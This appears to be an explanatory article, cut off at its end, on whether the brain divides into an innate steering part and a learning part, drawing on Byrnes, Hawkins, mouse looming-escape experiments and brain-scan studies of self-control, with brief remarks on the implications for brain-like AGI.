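# Innate drives and learned world models in the brain and in brain-like AI

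## The two-part picture of the brain and of an AI agent

A man at his desk at midnight has an hour of work left on a presentation for the morning. He wants both to sleep and to finish. A common explanation attributes the desire to sleep to something old and deep in the brain, and the desire to finish to the reasoning part above it.

That answer is a rough version of a serious idea. Some researchers in neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI) divide the brain into two parts. Genes mostly specify the wiring of the small part, which issues rewards and runs reflexes. The much larger part learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. These researchers disagree about what this division implies for the man at the desk. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and brain theorist, describes an old brain and a new one in conflict. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, holds that both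 wants ultimately come from innate drives and that a single system evaluates them. The dispute matters outside psychology too, because engineers already build simple learning agents on a similar plan and may one day build far more capable ones.

### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

Byrnes calls the large part the *learning subsystem* and the small part the *steering subsystem*. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes 2022, revised 2026) puts three structures in the learning subsystem: the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, in which he includes the hippocampus; the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex; and the cerebellum, at the back of the skull. He assigns the amygdala, best known for its role in fear, partly to the cortex and partly to the striatum. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The steering subsystem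 consists mainly of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates things like hunger and body temperature, and the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord.

The two parts differ in whether they *learn from scratch*. A system learns from scratch if its outputs start out useless to the organism and become useful only through learning. An artificial neural network with random initial settings fits this definition, and so does an empty flash drive. On Byrnes's hypothesis, genes still supply the cortex with its learning rules, its large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each region learns, but not with its content. He gives the made-up example of a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song from birth but has no instructions for singing one. The bird learns to sing by trial and error. Most people would call the resulting behaviour innate,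 although a system that learns from scratch produced it.

The steering subsystem can also change during life. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that strengthens as the mouse wins fights and makes the mouse more aggressive. He treats this as something like a counter in a computer program, since one quantity changes for one purpose, and he sees little sense in asking whether a bigger version would learn better. A cortex adjusts an enormous number of connections, and a bigger one probably would learn better.

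The exact boundary is Byrnes's own proposal, and he has moved it. He first counted 96% of the brain as learning from scratch, but in 2024 he removed the thalamus and a region called the pallidum and lowered the figure to "more than 90%". Other researchers would reject the whole division. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker hold that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules, and animal experiments provide evidence relevant to this dispute. A commenter on Byrnes's essay raised a more basic objection, that a brain is never switched on with random settings because growth and learning overlap from the womb onwards. Byrnes replied by asking whether a program that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, could be one that learns from scratch. The commenter agreed that it could, but doubted that the real cortex works in such a slow way. By this test,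 learning from scratch can still describe what the cortex computes, but the test doesn't settle how much of a head start evolution gave it.

The steering subsystem runs reflexes and other behaviour that an animal needs from birth, and it sends training signals to the learning subsystem. Some of these signals are rewards, which depend on *innate drives* (also called primary rewards). These are built-in circuits that make some things rewarding or aversive in themselves, such as food to a hungry animal, or pain. Adam Marblestone, who researches both brains and AI, explains in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* why evolution would need many of these drives. An animal that learned only from failing to survive or reproduce would learn too late, so it needs earlier rewards, for warmth, play, exploration or company. These rewards differ by species. On this view, squirrels and humans have broadly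 similar learning machinery, and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystem rewards different things.

### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get more of it. The *reward function* is the rule that computes the reward. A programmer might write one that returns 1 whenever the agent gets food and 0 otherwise.

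Reward of this sort comes only at the end, when the food arrives. To act well before then the agent needs a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or a plan. The part of the agent that learns it is the *critic*. Suppose that a bell always rings shortly before the food. At the outset the bell means nothing to the agent, so its value is 0. One standard way to correct the estimate, temporal-difference learning, uses this rule:

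new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + value of what comes next − old value)

The bracket holds the prediction error, which is the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected a moment ago. The learning rate sets how much of that error the agent corrects at once. Take a learning rate of 0.5, and let the episode end with the food, so that the value of what comes next is 0. (Textbooks usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which this example leaves out.)

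- After the first pairing of bell and food, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the bell's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- After the second, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

A third pairing would raise the value to 0.875, and further pairings would move it closer to 1 as the error shrinks. If no food came on the third trial instead, the error would be −0.75 and the value would drop to 0.375.

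The method gets its name from the way a prediction can train an earlier prediction, with no reward in between. Suppose a light now comes on before the bell, and the bell's value is 0.75. When the bell rings there is still no food, so the reward is 0, but the agent has moved from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.75. The error is 0 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, and the light's value rises to 0.375.

The critic only estimates value. A second part, the *actor*, selects actions, and an agent with both has an actor-critic design. If the agent happens to press a lever that rings the bell, the jump in value gives a positive error, and the actor becomes more likely to press the lever again. So far, the agent can learn to do only what it has first done by chance. It can overcome this limit with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will happen, including the results of the agent's own actions.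 Suppose the agent has learned, while wandering with no food in sight, that a certain door leads to the lever. It can then use the model to predict the sequence from door to lever to bell, look up the value at the end, and go through the door, although it has never been rewarded for doing so. This is planning, and *model-based reinforcement learning* combines planning with learning from reward.

The reward function in the example rewards only food, but the agent comes to seek out a bell, a lever and a door. An observer who watched only its behaviour might think it likes doors. The presentation on the man's desk could be like the door, in that no innate circuit refers to it and he came to want it because of what his brain learned about its consequences. A reward function can also have several terms. If a programmer added a reward for warmth, the agent would sometimes face a plan that leads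 to food and another that leads to a warm corner, with nearly equal scores. It would then have something like a conflict, even though it has only one critic.

### From agent to brain

The parts of such an agent have rough counterparts in the brain, which are listed in the table. The rows follow Byrnes's proposal, except for the last, which is based on older and more widely known work on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal.

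| Part of the agent | Nearest counterpart in the brain |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Critic, with its value function | Striatum |
| World model | Cortex |
| Actor | Cortex, with no clean separation from the world model |
| Prediction error | Activity of some dopamine neurons |

That last match helped persuade many people that the comparison is worth making. Marblestone recounts that neuroscientists found some dopamine neurons that respond much like the error term in the equation, and that DeepMind drew partly on this work for its 2013 program that learned to play Atari games.

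The fit is looser for training signals, because the agent above receives one number while a brain seems to have many signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which serve different compartments of the fly's learning centre. Byrnes proposes that the human brain contains hundreds or thousands of *thought assessors*, learned predictors that each take the current thought as input and predict one signal of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps or crying. One predicts *valence*, his term for the brain's overall evaluation of the current thought as good or bad, which determines whether the thought is kept. He therefore compares a brain-like machine to an actor-critic agent whose value function has many dimensions, in the 2022 note announcing the end of his series on the subject.

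A textbook reward function depends on the state of the world and on what the agent does. A biological one can also depend on memory and on who is present, as songbirds show. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and practises against it, and Marblestone describes dopamine neurons whose firing tracks how close each note comes to that memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the song stays as it is.

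Byrnes also departs from the textbook on the value function. The standard one estimates the sum of all future rewards, but he suspects that the brain's version is closer to an estimate of the next reward, whenever it comes. His example is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. This argument relies on introspection, and he does not think much depends on it. The table also leaves out reflexes and the cerebellum. The simple agent has no reflexes, whereas the steering subsystem can move the body without using anything learned. Byrnes thinks a general intelligence could do without a cerebellum, since some people live independently and hold down jobs without one. By January 2026, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he was describing the brain's method as a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement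 learning. The agent is therefore a guide to which questions to ask about the brain, but what is true of the agent is not automatically true of the brain.

### Where the idea came from

Hawkins's division of the brain into old and new is the version most general readers know. In his account, the new brain is the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, and it learns a model of the world. Byrnes borrowed much from Hawkins but dropped the words "old" and "new", and instead divided the brain into the parts that learn from scratch and the parts that don't.

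Another source is work on how a few simple innate signals could train a sophisticated learner. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman proposed a computer model of how infants might learn to recognise hands. It starts with a built-in detector for events in which one thing sets another moving. The thing that causes the motion is usually a hand, so the detector can label examples of hands for the learning system. A built-in face detector picks out the eyes. Once the system recognises hands, it can learn to tell where another person is looking, because people tend to look towards what their hands are doing.

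Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording made a more general proposal in 2016. Engineers train a neural network to reduce its cost function, a measure of how badly it is doing. Marblestone says that progress in deep learning led him to suggest that evolution built many highly specific cost functions into the brain, which might train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. In this proposal, the inherited knowledge is in the cost functions, and the learner is fairly generic.

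Byrnes developed the picture in a series of 15 posts, which his page *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* dates to January to May 2022. He revised the series in 2024 and 2026. Much of it deals with how learned ideas could come to trigger innate reactions, a problem that the earlier proposals had left largely open. People feel shame in front of colleagues and dread deadlines, yet a fixed circuit in the hypothalamus has no representation of a colleague or a deadline. Byrnes's answer is the thought assessors. In his *Asterisk* essay, Marblestone presents this work to a wider public and sides with it. He had argued for a similar view himself, so the essay adds less independent support than it might seem to. He openly acknowledges the gaps, calling the theory "far from validated in its details", and thinks that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and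 more than a few years.

### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could reason and act across the whole range of tasks that people can do. *Brain-like AGI* is a hypothetical AGI whose algorithms use the brain's principles of learning and motivation. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes leaves out hardware that imitates the electrical spikes of neurons, and it doesn't matter to him whether engineers copy the brain's methods or reinvent them independently.

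No brain-like AGI exists. The large language models behind today's chatbots learn first by predicting human text, and Byrnes regards them as a different class of algorithm. Marblestone concludes that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, this theory of the brain is of little use for AI safety. The theory's relevance to machines depends on a disputed forecast about how engineers will build them.

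If the forecast is right, the programmers of such a machine will have to write its reward function, which need not resemble the human one. In the abstract of the preprint edition of the series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes says that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. If so, a machine with the same learning abilities but a different reward function would have no reason to develop those desires. It would still be a *steered optimizer*, a learning planner whose goals are repeatedly adjusted by signals from a separate system while it runs, but those signals could give it goals that no human drive would produce.

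The man at the desk and the hypothetical machine share a design, with a learning part and a steering part, that raises two questions. The first is whether, when a creature with this design wants incompatible things, the conflict is between the two parts or among drives that one system has to weigh against each other. The second is what a machine built this way would come to want, and whether engineers could correct it.

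## A mouse and an overhead shadow: are innate and learned circuits separate?

Both questions presuppose that the brain has two parts of this kind. One way to check is to study a reaction that an animal can't safely learn by trial and error. A mouse's reaction to a hawk overhead is an example, because one mistake could kill the mouse.

### Mice under an expanding disc

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put laboratory mice one at a time into a box with a computer monitor covering most of the ceiling and an opaque nest in one corner. Each mouse had ten minutes to explore. Then, when it crossed the middle of the box, a black disc appeared above it and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of visual angle in a quarter of a second. A spread hand at arm's length covers about 20 degrees. The display repeated 15 times.

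Most of the ten mice in the first group ran to the nest. Three of them set off within 250 milliseconds, before the disc had finished growing. The mice that didn't run froze, often until the display ended.

A second group of ten mice saw displays that shared some features with the black disc: a white disc that grew, a white disc that shrank, and a disc that darkened without changing size. None of these made a mouse run within a second. The growing black disc still did, even though the same mice saw it last, when they had had the most time to get used to discs. A disc that grew ten times more slowly had no such effect, and one that grew ten times faster produced slower escapes. The growing black disc also had no effect when it appeared on a monitor below the floor.

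The case for calling the reaction innate is that the mice reacted the first time they saw the disc, and mice from a breeding laboratory have no experience of hawks. But the reaction varies. The laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech during the study, and the Harvard mice always fled, while some of the Caltech mice froze. Yilmaz and Meister suspect that housing conditions had affected the animals' internal state. The disc's position also matters. In a later experiment, *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* found that mice escaped in 42 of 56 trials with the disc overhead, but in only 36 of 68 with the disc to one side.

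An innate reaction need not be present at birth. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* reports tests on mice as young as 16 days, a few days after their eyes open. Eleven of the 12 youngest did not run, although four froze. Mice of that age barely move around, so limited mobility may explain this as much as limited vision.

### The route through the midbrain

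In 2018 Dominic Evans and others in Tiago Branco's laboratory in London traced the signal into the brain. They varied the contrast of the disc and found that mice escaped more often and more vigorously when the contrast was higher. The results fitted a simple model in which the mouse runs once the level of threat passes a threshold.

The group traced this calculation to two neighbouring structures in the midbrain, the top of the brainstem. The superior colliculus receives signals directly from the eye, and its neurons became more active as the threat became more conspicuous. Neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal grey became active only when the mouse escaped. The threshold comes from the connection between the two, which is so weak and unreliable that only strong, sustained activity in the colliculus gets across it.

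The group then silenced each structure with a drug, muscimol. Seven mice with a silenced periaqueductal grey mostly froze instead of running. Ten mice with a silenced colliculus lost most of their defensive reactions. Four mice with a silenced primary visual cortex and four with a silenced amygdala escaped with less vigour, but the experimenters detected no change in how often they escaped. Four mice per group are too few to rule out a modest change, but the effect was much smaller than that of silencing the colliculus.

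The mice also learned from the discs. After repeated high-contrast displays, seven mice cut the time they spent in the threatened area from 35% to 5%. This is what we would expect from the two-part picture, in which an innate circuit handles the emergency and a learning system later steers the animal away from the place.

Differences between species can arise in the same circuit. In 2025 researchers compared two related species of North American mouse, one of which needs a stronger threat before it runs. The disc activated the colliculus in both species. When the researchers suppressed the periaqueductal grey in the species that runs more readily, its escapes began as late as those of the other species.

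Escape is still more flexible than a simple reflex like a knee jerk. The review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* stresses that although the path from eye to escape is short, many variables affect whether an animal runs. One is the activity of inhibitory neurons in part of the thalamus. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, experimenters suppressed these neurons, and the chance of escape from a faint disc rose from 37% to 82%. Another is the animal's past encounters with threats, which *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* examines. Evidently, outside influences can strongly affect a circuit that is still innate in the sense that matters here, because the animal did not have to learn what to fear.

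### Why an innate reaction would need its own detector

Byrnes uses the mouse's alarm circuit to argue for a general point about brains. The argument has five steps:

1. The visual cortex learns from scratch, and builds up a catalogue of patterns from what the animal sees.
2. One of those patterns may come to correspond to a dark shape growing overhead. Or none may.
3. Even if one does, the neurons that represent it will depend on the animal's experience and on how its cortex happened to start out. The genome contains no information about which neurons these will be.
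4. Genes therefore cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the circuit that makes the mouse run.
5. So an innate reaction to a sight needs a separate detector, one that does not learn from scratch and whose output comes from the same cells in every mouse.

If this is right, the brain has to process each sense twice. Visual signals go to the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, and taste signals go to an area of cortex and a cluster of neurons in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. In fruit flies, smell signals go to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which Byrnes assigns to the innate side. The neuroscientist David Linden has cited this double processing as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes thinks it is good design and says he would put two sensory systems into an AGI.

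The steps follow from one another, but the critics deny the first, and the colliculus is only weak evidence for it because other theories also predict a separate detector. A direct line from the eye to the midbrain saves time, and it is also very old. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *How brain calculates quick escape* describes the optic tectum, the colliculus's equivalent in other vertebrates, as the main detector of looming objects since early in vertebrate evolution. A mouse could have inherited this detector even if its visual cortex also had plenty of built-in knowledge.

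A better test is whether the colliculus needs the cortex to tell a looming object from other things, and it apparently doesn't. Zhao, Liu and Cang (2014), in *Visual cortex modulates the magnitude but not the selectivity of looming-evoked responses*, concluded that the cortex affects how strongly the colliculus responds but not what it responds to. The retina makes some of this distinction before the signal reaches the brain. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies a type of cell in the mouse's eye that responds strongly to looming but not to related kinds of motion.

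Mice also flee from certain noises, but this reaction fits the argument less well because the cortex seems to be more involved. *Direct auditory cortical input to the lateral periaqueductal gray* describes a direct connection from the auditory cortex to the periaqueductal grey, and mice ran when the experimenters activated it with light. *Corticostriatal control of defense behavior in mice induced by auditory looming cues* links the reaction to approaching sounds with a path through the cortex and striatum. Byrnes places both regions in the learning subsystem. If the auditory cortex starts out without useful content, it is unclear why an innate reaction would depend on it.

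One possible answer is that the mice had learned earlier in life to associate such sounds with alarm. Another is that the cortex adds to a reaction that a lower circuit can also produce; switching on the route from the colliculus made mice run faster and sooner than switching on the one from the auditory cortex. But step 4 also has a gap, because genes may be able to single out a region even if they can't single out a particular learned cell. A connection from the auditory cortex as a whole could signal that something loud or sudden is happening, whatever its individual cells have learned. The argument is therefore strongest for fine-grained content, such as the difference between a hawk and a pigeon, and weaker for anything genes could locate by region.

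The argument doesn't cover learned content that triggers an innate reaction, as when a person blushes at a memory. In Byrnes's model, the thought assessors handle these cases.

### Newborns, rewired ferrets and cell types

Evidence for the first step has to come from elsewhere. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes draws on general considerations about how brains work, data on newborns, the similarity of different areas of cortex, and pattern separation, in which a brain region recodes its inputs so that similar ones become easier to tell apart. Byrnes thinks this recoding is partly random. If so, genes could not specify the code in advance, and whatever receives the output would have to learn what it means. He isn't sure whether neuroscientists would regard his hypothesis as mainstream.

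The best-known work on newborns is about faces. In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that babies are born with a simple mechanism that directs their gaze towards face-like patterns, and that a second system, in the cortex, learns about faces from what the babies then look at. Byrnes cites this as a case of the brainstem steering the attention of a learning system. It illustrates his division of labour well, but it doesn't rule out a cortex with some innate knowledge of its own.

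Surgery gives a rougher test. Rats whose cortex is removed soon after birth can still walk, eat, groom and play, so the circuits below the cortex must be enough for these activities in those rats. Intact rats may well use their cortex for them.

The ferret experiments bear more directly on what the cortex contains. Surgeons rewired the brains of newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to the orientation of lines, as cells in the visual cortex normally do, and the animals could use the signals to see. The auditory cortex was evidently not restricted to processing sound.

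People disagree about how much follows from this. The online essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the idea of a general learner with the "evolved modularity" of evolutionary psychology. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, whose approach Pinker popularised, argue that natural selection produced many specialised mental mechanisms, each for a recurring problem, such as detecting people who cheat in an exchange. A critic of the essay pointed out that particular brain regions do particular jobs, and that the layout is much the same across people and even species. The essay's reply is that the evidence from the ferrets and from blind people whose visual areas learn to process echoes is "decisive".

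That is too strong. The ferrets do show that a stable layout needn't come from built-in content. Each region might do the same job in every brain because it receives the same inputs. But sights and sounds may pose similar problems to a cortex, and an experiment on the orientation of lines is weak evidence about reasoning over social exchange. Some apparent modules might also come from innate biases in attention. A baby that keeps looking at faces will give its cortex a lot of practice with them, and a specialised region could result.

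Chen and Macosko (2026) make a newer argument in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, based on the kinds of cell in each part of the brain. They draw on recent atlases that sort the neurons of the mouse brain by which genes are active in them. The atlases show the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have the most variety, and one estimate put it at 1,000 types. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum have far more neurons than the deep regions, but mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations.

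Chen and Macosko use Byrnes's two subsystems to explain the contrast. A general learner can improve by adding more copies of the same unit, as engineers do when they enlarge a neural network. They note that the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years, which would be hard to explain if each addition needed its own design. But each innate behaviour needs its own circuit. Swallowing requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order, with adjustments for breathing and for what is in the mouth, and it is one of hundreds of such behaviours.

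Byrnes's hypothesis would predict this sort of pattern, and the atlases were not made to test it. Chen and Macosko's interpretation is less independent, since they thank Byrnes for the inspiration and for help with the writing. Their preprint has also not been peer reviewed. Nor does a small range of cell types prove that the cortex begins without content. The atlases count cell types, which are like the components of a computer chip. A chip has only a few kinds of component, repeated many times, but its designers can still build very specific functions into it through the connections.

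### A head start from evolution

Engineers often train a network on one large body of data and then adapt it to a particular task. Some people think of evolution as a similar first round of training, which gives the brain a useful starting state that learning refines. On this view, a single pathway could hold both inherited and learned knowledge, and the boundary between innate and learned circuits would largely disappear.

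Byrnes objects that real animals seem to have two pathways. Besides the fruit fly, he points to a study of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which reported one pathway for learned responses to smells and another for innate ones. He adds that he doesn't know to what extent the worm's learning pathway starts from scratch. An animal could have a separate innate pathway and also a learning pathway that is partly innate, so finding two pathways doesn't show whether the learning one starts from scratch.

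Research on how the cortex learns doesn't settle the question either. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that the neocortex learns by a general-purpose method, predicting what will happen next about five times a second, comparing each prediction with what does happen, and adjusting its connections by the difference. He describes his conclusion as "deliberately provocative". In an experiment he cites, connections between neurons strengthened when activity rose from 25 to 50 pulses a second, weakened when it fell from 50 to 25, and didn't change when it stayed at either rate. If he is right, the cortex has a learning rule powerful enough to acquire most of its content, but a system with the same rule could also begin with some content already in place.

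The evidence therefore suggests that the cortex gets most of its detailed content from experience. The evidence on whether it starts with nothing useful is much weaker.

### Why the triune brain failed

Dividing the brain into an innate part and a learning part may remind readers of the triune brain, a theory that neuroscientists have abandoned. Paul MacLean developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, and Carl Sagan helped make it famous. In this theory, the brain has three layers that evolved in sequence. The oldest is a "lizard brain" made up of the brainstem and the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. The limbic system surrounds it and contains the hypothalamus, hippocampus and amygdala. The outermost layer is the neocortex, held to be responsible for human intelligence.

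The evolutionary story is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers, including the tissue from which the neocortex later evolved. The grouping is also poor, because it puts the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and temperature, with the hippocampus, which stores memories. Neither their function nor their development in the embryo justifies this.

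Byrnes admits that his two parts closely resemble MacLean's three, but he says he sorts them by whether they learn from scratch and doesn't claim that one is older. On his account both parts are ancient, and the fruit fly's mushroom body may even share an origin with the human cortex. Evolution mainly changed their relative size. The telencephalon, which roughly corresponds to the cortex and striatum, takes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's and 87% of a human's. Chen and Macosko divide the brain the same way, and they add that the steering subsystem produces motives such as compassion and curiosity, which MacLean's theory would have placed in a higher part of the brain.

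This answers the objection about evolution. The objection about grouping is harder to answer, because Byrnes's groups are only as reliable as the evidence that each member learns from scratch, and he has already had to move the thalamus and pallidum between groups.

The triune brain also encouraged people to think of the layers as separate agents, with the newest in command. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) rejects that picture on anatomical grounds. The cortex controls behaviour only indirectly, through connections from its layer 5 to older motor centres below it, many of which remain essential. Attention may come from competition among the cortex's outputs where they converge on those centres. A mouse that walks to its nest because it remembers the way and a mouse that bolts there under a shadow may use much of the same machinery in the brainstem. The two-part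 picture is consistent with this as a claim about where a circuit's content comes from, but it would be false if it also meant that each part has its own way of controlling the body.

### How sharp the boundary has to be

Byrnes doesn't insist on an exact border. When a reader asked him whether curiosity might come from how the cortex is organised rather than from the hypothalamus or brainstem, he replied that signals from the cortex certainly feed into the calculation of reward. He added that when a particular connection between the two sides does something specific, the choice of which side to assign it to is a little arbitrary.

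The important claim for the arguments about AI is that nobody can predict where a learned concept will be stored, so nobody can simply write that location into a reward function. Engineers face this problem when they start a network from random settings, whatever turns out to be true of mice. If the network starts with some knowledge, they still face it for every concept the network learns later.

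The arguments about human conflict instead require that the circuits which ultimately make things good or bad for us are mostly innate, and that everything else we want develops from their signals. This could still be true if the cortex had a head start in recognising edges, faces or speech, but not if it had built-in goals of its own. In that case, the man at his desk might want to finish his presentation because of something in his cortex that doesn't depend on hunger, status or any other innate drive, and it would make more sense to describe him as a new brain fighting an old one. The looming experiments can't exclude this, because they tested what mice recognise and how they escape, not where long-term goals come from.

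## A dieter and a cake: the old brain against the new brain

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins describes people as a new brain fighting an old one, and his standard example is a piece of cake. The neocortex has learned that cake can lead to obesity and disease, but older parts of the brain respond to how it looks and smells. Hawkins writes that "the old brain usually wins" this battle, so a person who leaves home in the morning determined to eat well may still eat the cake when it appears.

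Hawkins designed early handheld computers, including the PalmPilot, before he co-founded Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex. He calls the battle between the old brain and the new brain an underlying theme of his book, and uses it to explain problems including failed diets, population growth and the danger of nuclear weapons. It also supports his view that intelligent machines would not turn on us.

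### Two roommates

Hawkins compares the two parts of the brain to roommates with separate agendas who have to cooperate. The neocortex is at a disadvantage because it can move the body only through older regions. In his example, we can decide to hold our breath, but the brainstem takes back control when it detects that the body needs oxygen.

Cake is a less clear case than breathing. Nobody needs a plan to start breathing again, but a dieter who wants cake has to remember what is in the fridge, walk to the kitchen and cut a slice. Those steps require the neocortex's model of the world, on Hawkins's own account, so the neocortex contributes much to both getting the cake and resisting it.

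In his foreword to the book, the biologist Richard Dawkins writes the conflict as a dialogue. The old brain's lines end in "Gimme", and the new brain objects because of what it has learned from books and doctors. Dawkins also uses the conflict to explain why pain is so unpleasant. An engineer might give an animal a painless warning flag that means "don't do that again". Dawkins suggests that the new brain would ignore such a flag whenever it conflicted with its plans, so natural selection made pain too strong to overrule.

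However, a theory with a single system instead of two brains can also explain why pain hurts. If one system adds up the good and bad consequences of each plan, pain still has to count heavily, or the animal would accept serious injuries for small gains.

A bigger difficulty comes from Hawkins's own description of the neocortex. He compares it to a map, which a general can use to surround an opposing army and a trader can use to exchange goods peacefully. The map doesn't favour either use. Likewise, he writes, the neocortex "does not create the goals", which come from the old brain. In his example, a hungry person's neocortex calmly identifies two routes to food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger and releases chemicals that stop the person from choosing that route.

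But if the neocortex is like a map and has no goals, it can predict that cake will make the dieter ill without preferring to avoid that outcome. Byrnes notices the same contradiction in Hawkins's hope that humanity will escape the old brain's influence. If "we" are the neocortex's model, and the model values nothing, then we could not want to escape.

To resolve this, Hawkins could say that some innate drive makes the predicted illness matter, in which case the dieter has two conflicting drives, as Byrnes believes. Or he could give the neocortex its own goals, which would preserve the battle between the old brain and the new but undermine his argument about AI, which relies on a neocortex without goals.

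### What brain scans show

The dieter's change of mind between morning and afternoon doesn't by itself establish that there are two systems, because a single smooth curve, amount ÷ (1 + k × days), can also produce it. Economists describe such changes with a rule in which an immediate reward counts in full, while a reward after *t* days is worth β × δᵗ × its amount. The factor δ reduces the value a little for each day of waiting, and β is a further penalty for anything that isn't immediate. The table gives an invented example of both, with β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 and k = 0.02.

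| Choice | Values under the β–δ rule | Values under the single curve |
|---|---|---|
| $20 today or $25 in 14 days | 20.00 and 15.20 | 20.00 and 19.53 |
| $20 in 14 days or $25 in 28 days | 12.16 and 13.21 | 15.63 and 16.03 |

Under both rules, the person takes the $20 when it is available today but waits for the $25 when both payments are at least two weeks away. We can't tell from behaviour like this whether the brain has one system or two, so researchers have looked at brain activity.

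Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004), in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, found evidence for two systems. Fourteen people chose between smaller gift certificates sooner and larger ones later, with delays of up to six weeks. A scanner measured their blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, as they chose. One set of regions, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, was more active when one of the options was immediate. Areas at the side of the frontal lobe and in the parietal lobe were active in all the choices. When these areas were more active relative to the first set, people tended to choose the later reward. In 2007 the group found a similar pattern in thirsty people choosing between sips of juice or water now and larger sips a few minutes later.

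There is a simpler explanation, though. People usually value an immediate reward more than a delayed one, so a region that tracks value in general would be more active when an immediate reward is on offer, even if it doesn't respond to immediacy itself.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, designed an experiment that could separate the two explanations. They scanned ten people as they chose between $20 now and a larger sum later. The immediate sum never changed, so differences in brain activity between trials had to come from the delayed offer. The researchers used the choices to estimate each person's k, which measures how quickly a reward loses value as the wait grows. Someone with a k of 0.01 per day would value $40 in 100 days at $40 ÷ (1 + 0.01 × 100) = $20, while someone with a k of 0.05 would value it at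 less than $7.

Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed these personal values, so in patient people it fell slowly as the delay grew. McClure's group had found the response to immediate rewards in these same regions. If the regions had belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than the person's own valuation did.

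In 2010, Kable and Glimcher tested the two-system theory again in *An "As Soon As Possible" Effect in Human Intertemporal Decision Making*. These regions tracked the value of both immediate and delayed rewards, and their activity did not depend on whether an immediate reward was available. The participants didn't always change their minds in the way the table shows, which is a problem for both rules.

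The experiment closest to the dieter's situation is in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, by Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009). They scanned the brains of 37 people who said they were dieting. Each person rated 50 foods for taste and health and then chose between each food and a reference food they had rated as neutral on both. The researchers used these choices to class 19 people as good at self-control and 18 as poor at it.

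In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, rose with how much the person wanted the food. This signal reflected both taste and health in the people with good self-control, but only taste in the others. The left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, higher up and to the side, was more active when people resisted temptation. The researchers proposed that this region gives health more weight in the ventromedial value signal.

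In *Can We Have a Second Helping?* (2022), Christin Scholz and colleagues repeated the experiment after publicly registering their analysis plan. They again found the value signal and the difference in how the groups weighed taste and health, but they didn't find strong support for the proposed role of the dorsolateral region. The evidence for the shared value signal is therefore stronger than the evidence for the explanation of how dieters control it.

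Other evidence also suggests that choosing involves more than adding up values. In *Lateral Prefrontal Cortex and Self-Control in Intertemporal Choice* (2010), Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left side of the prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, although their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. This suggests that some control process affects the choice separately from those ratings.

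None of this fits well with a battle between the neocortex and older structures. The medial and lateral prefrontal regions are both part of the cortex, so even if they do conflict, much of the struggle happens within Hawkins's new brain. Byrnes also draws the boundary differently, placing the striatum in the learning subsystem.

Hawkins could reply that old-brain regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem influence the value signal. The scans can't rule this out, because these regions are small and hard to image, and a shared signal could combine contributions from many sources. But the scans are evidence against the idea that the old and new brains each reach a separate decision and then compete for control of the body.

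### From the cake to the machine

Hawkins's argument about AI doesn't depend on who wins the battle over the cake. It depends on where drives come from:

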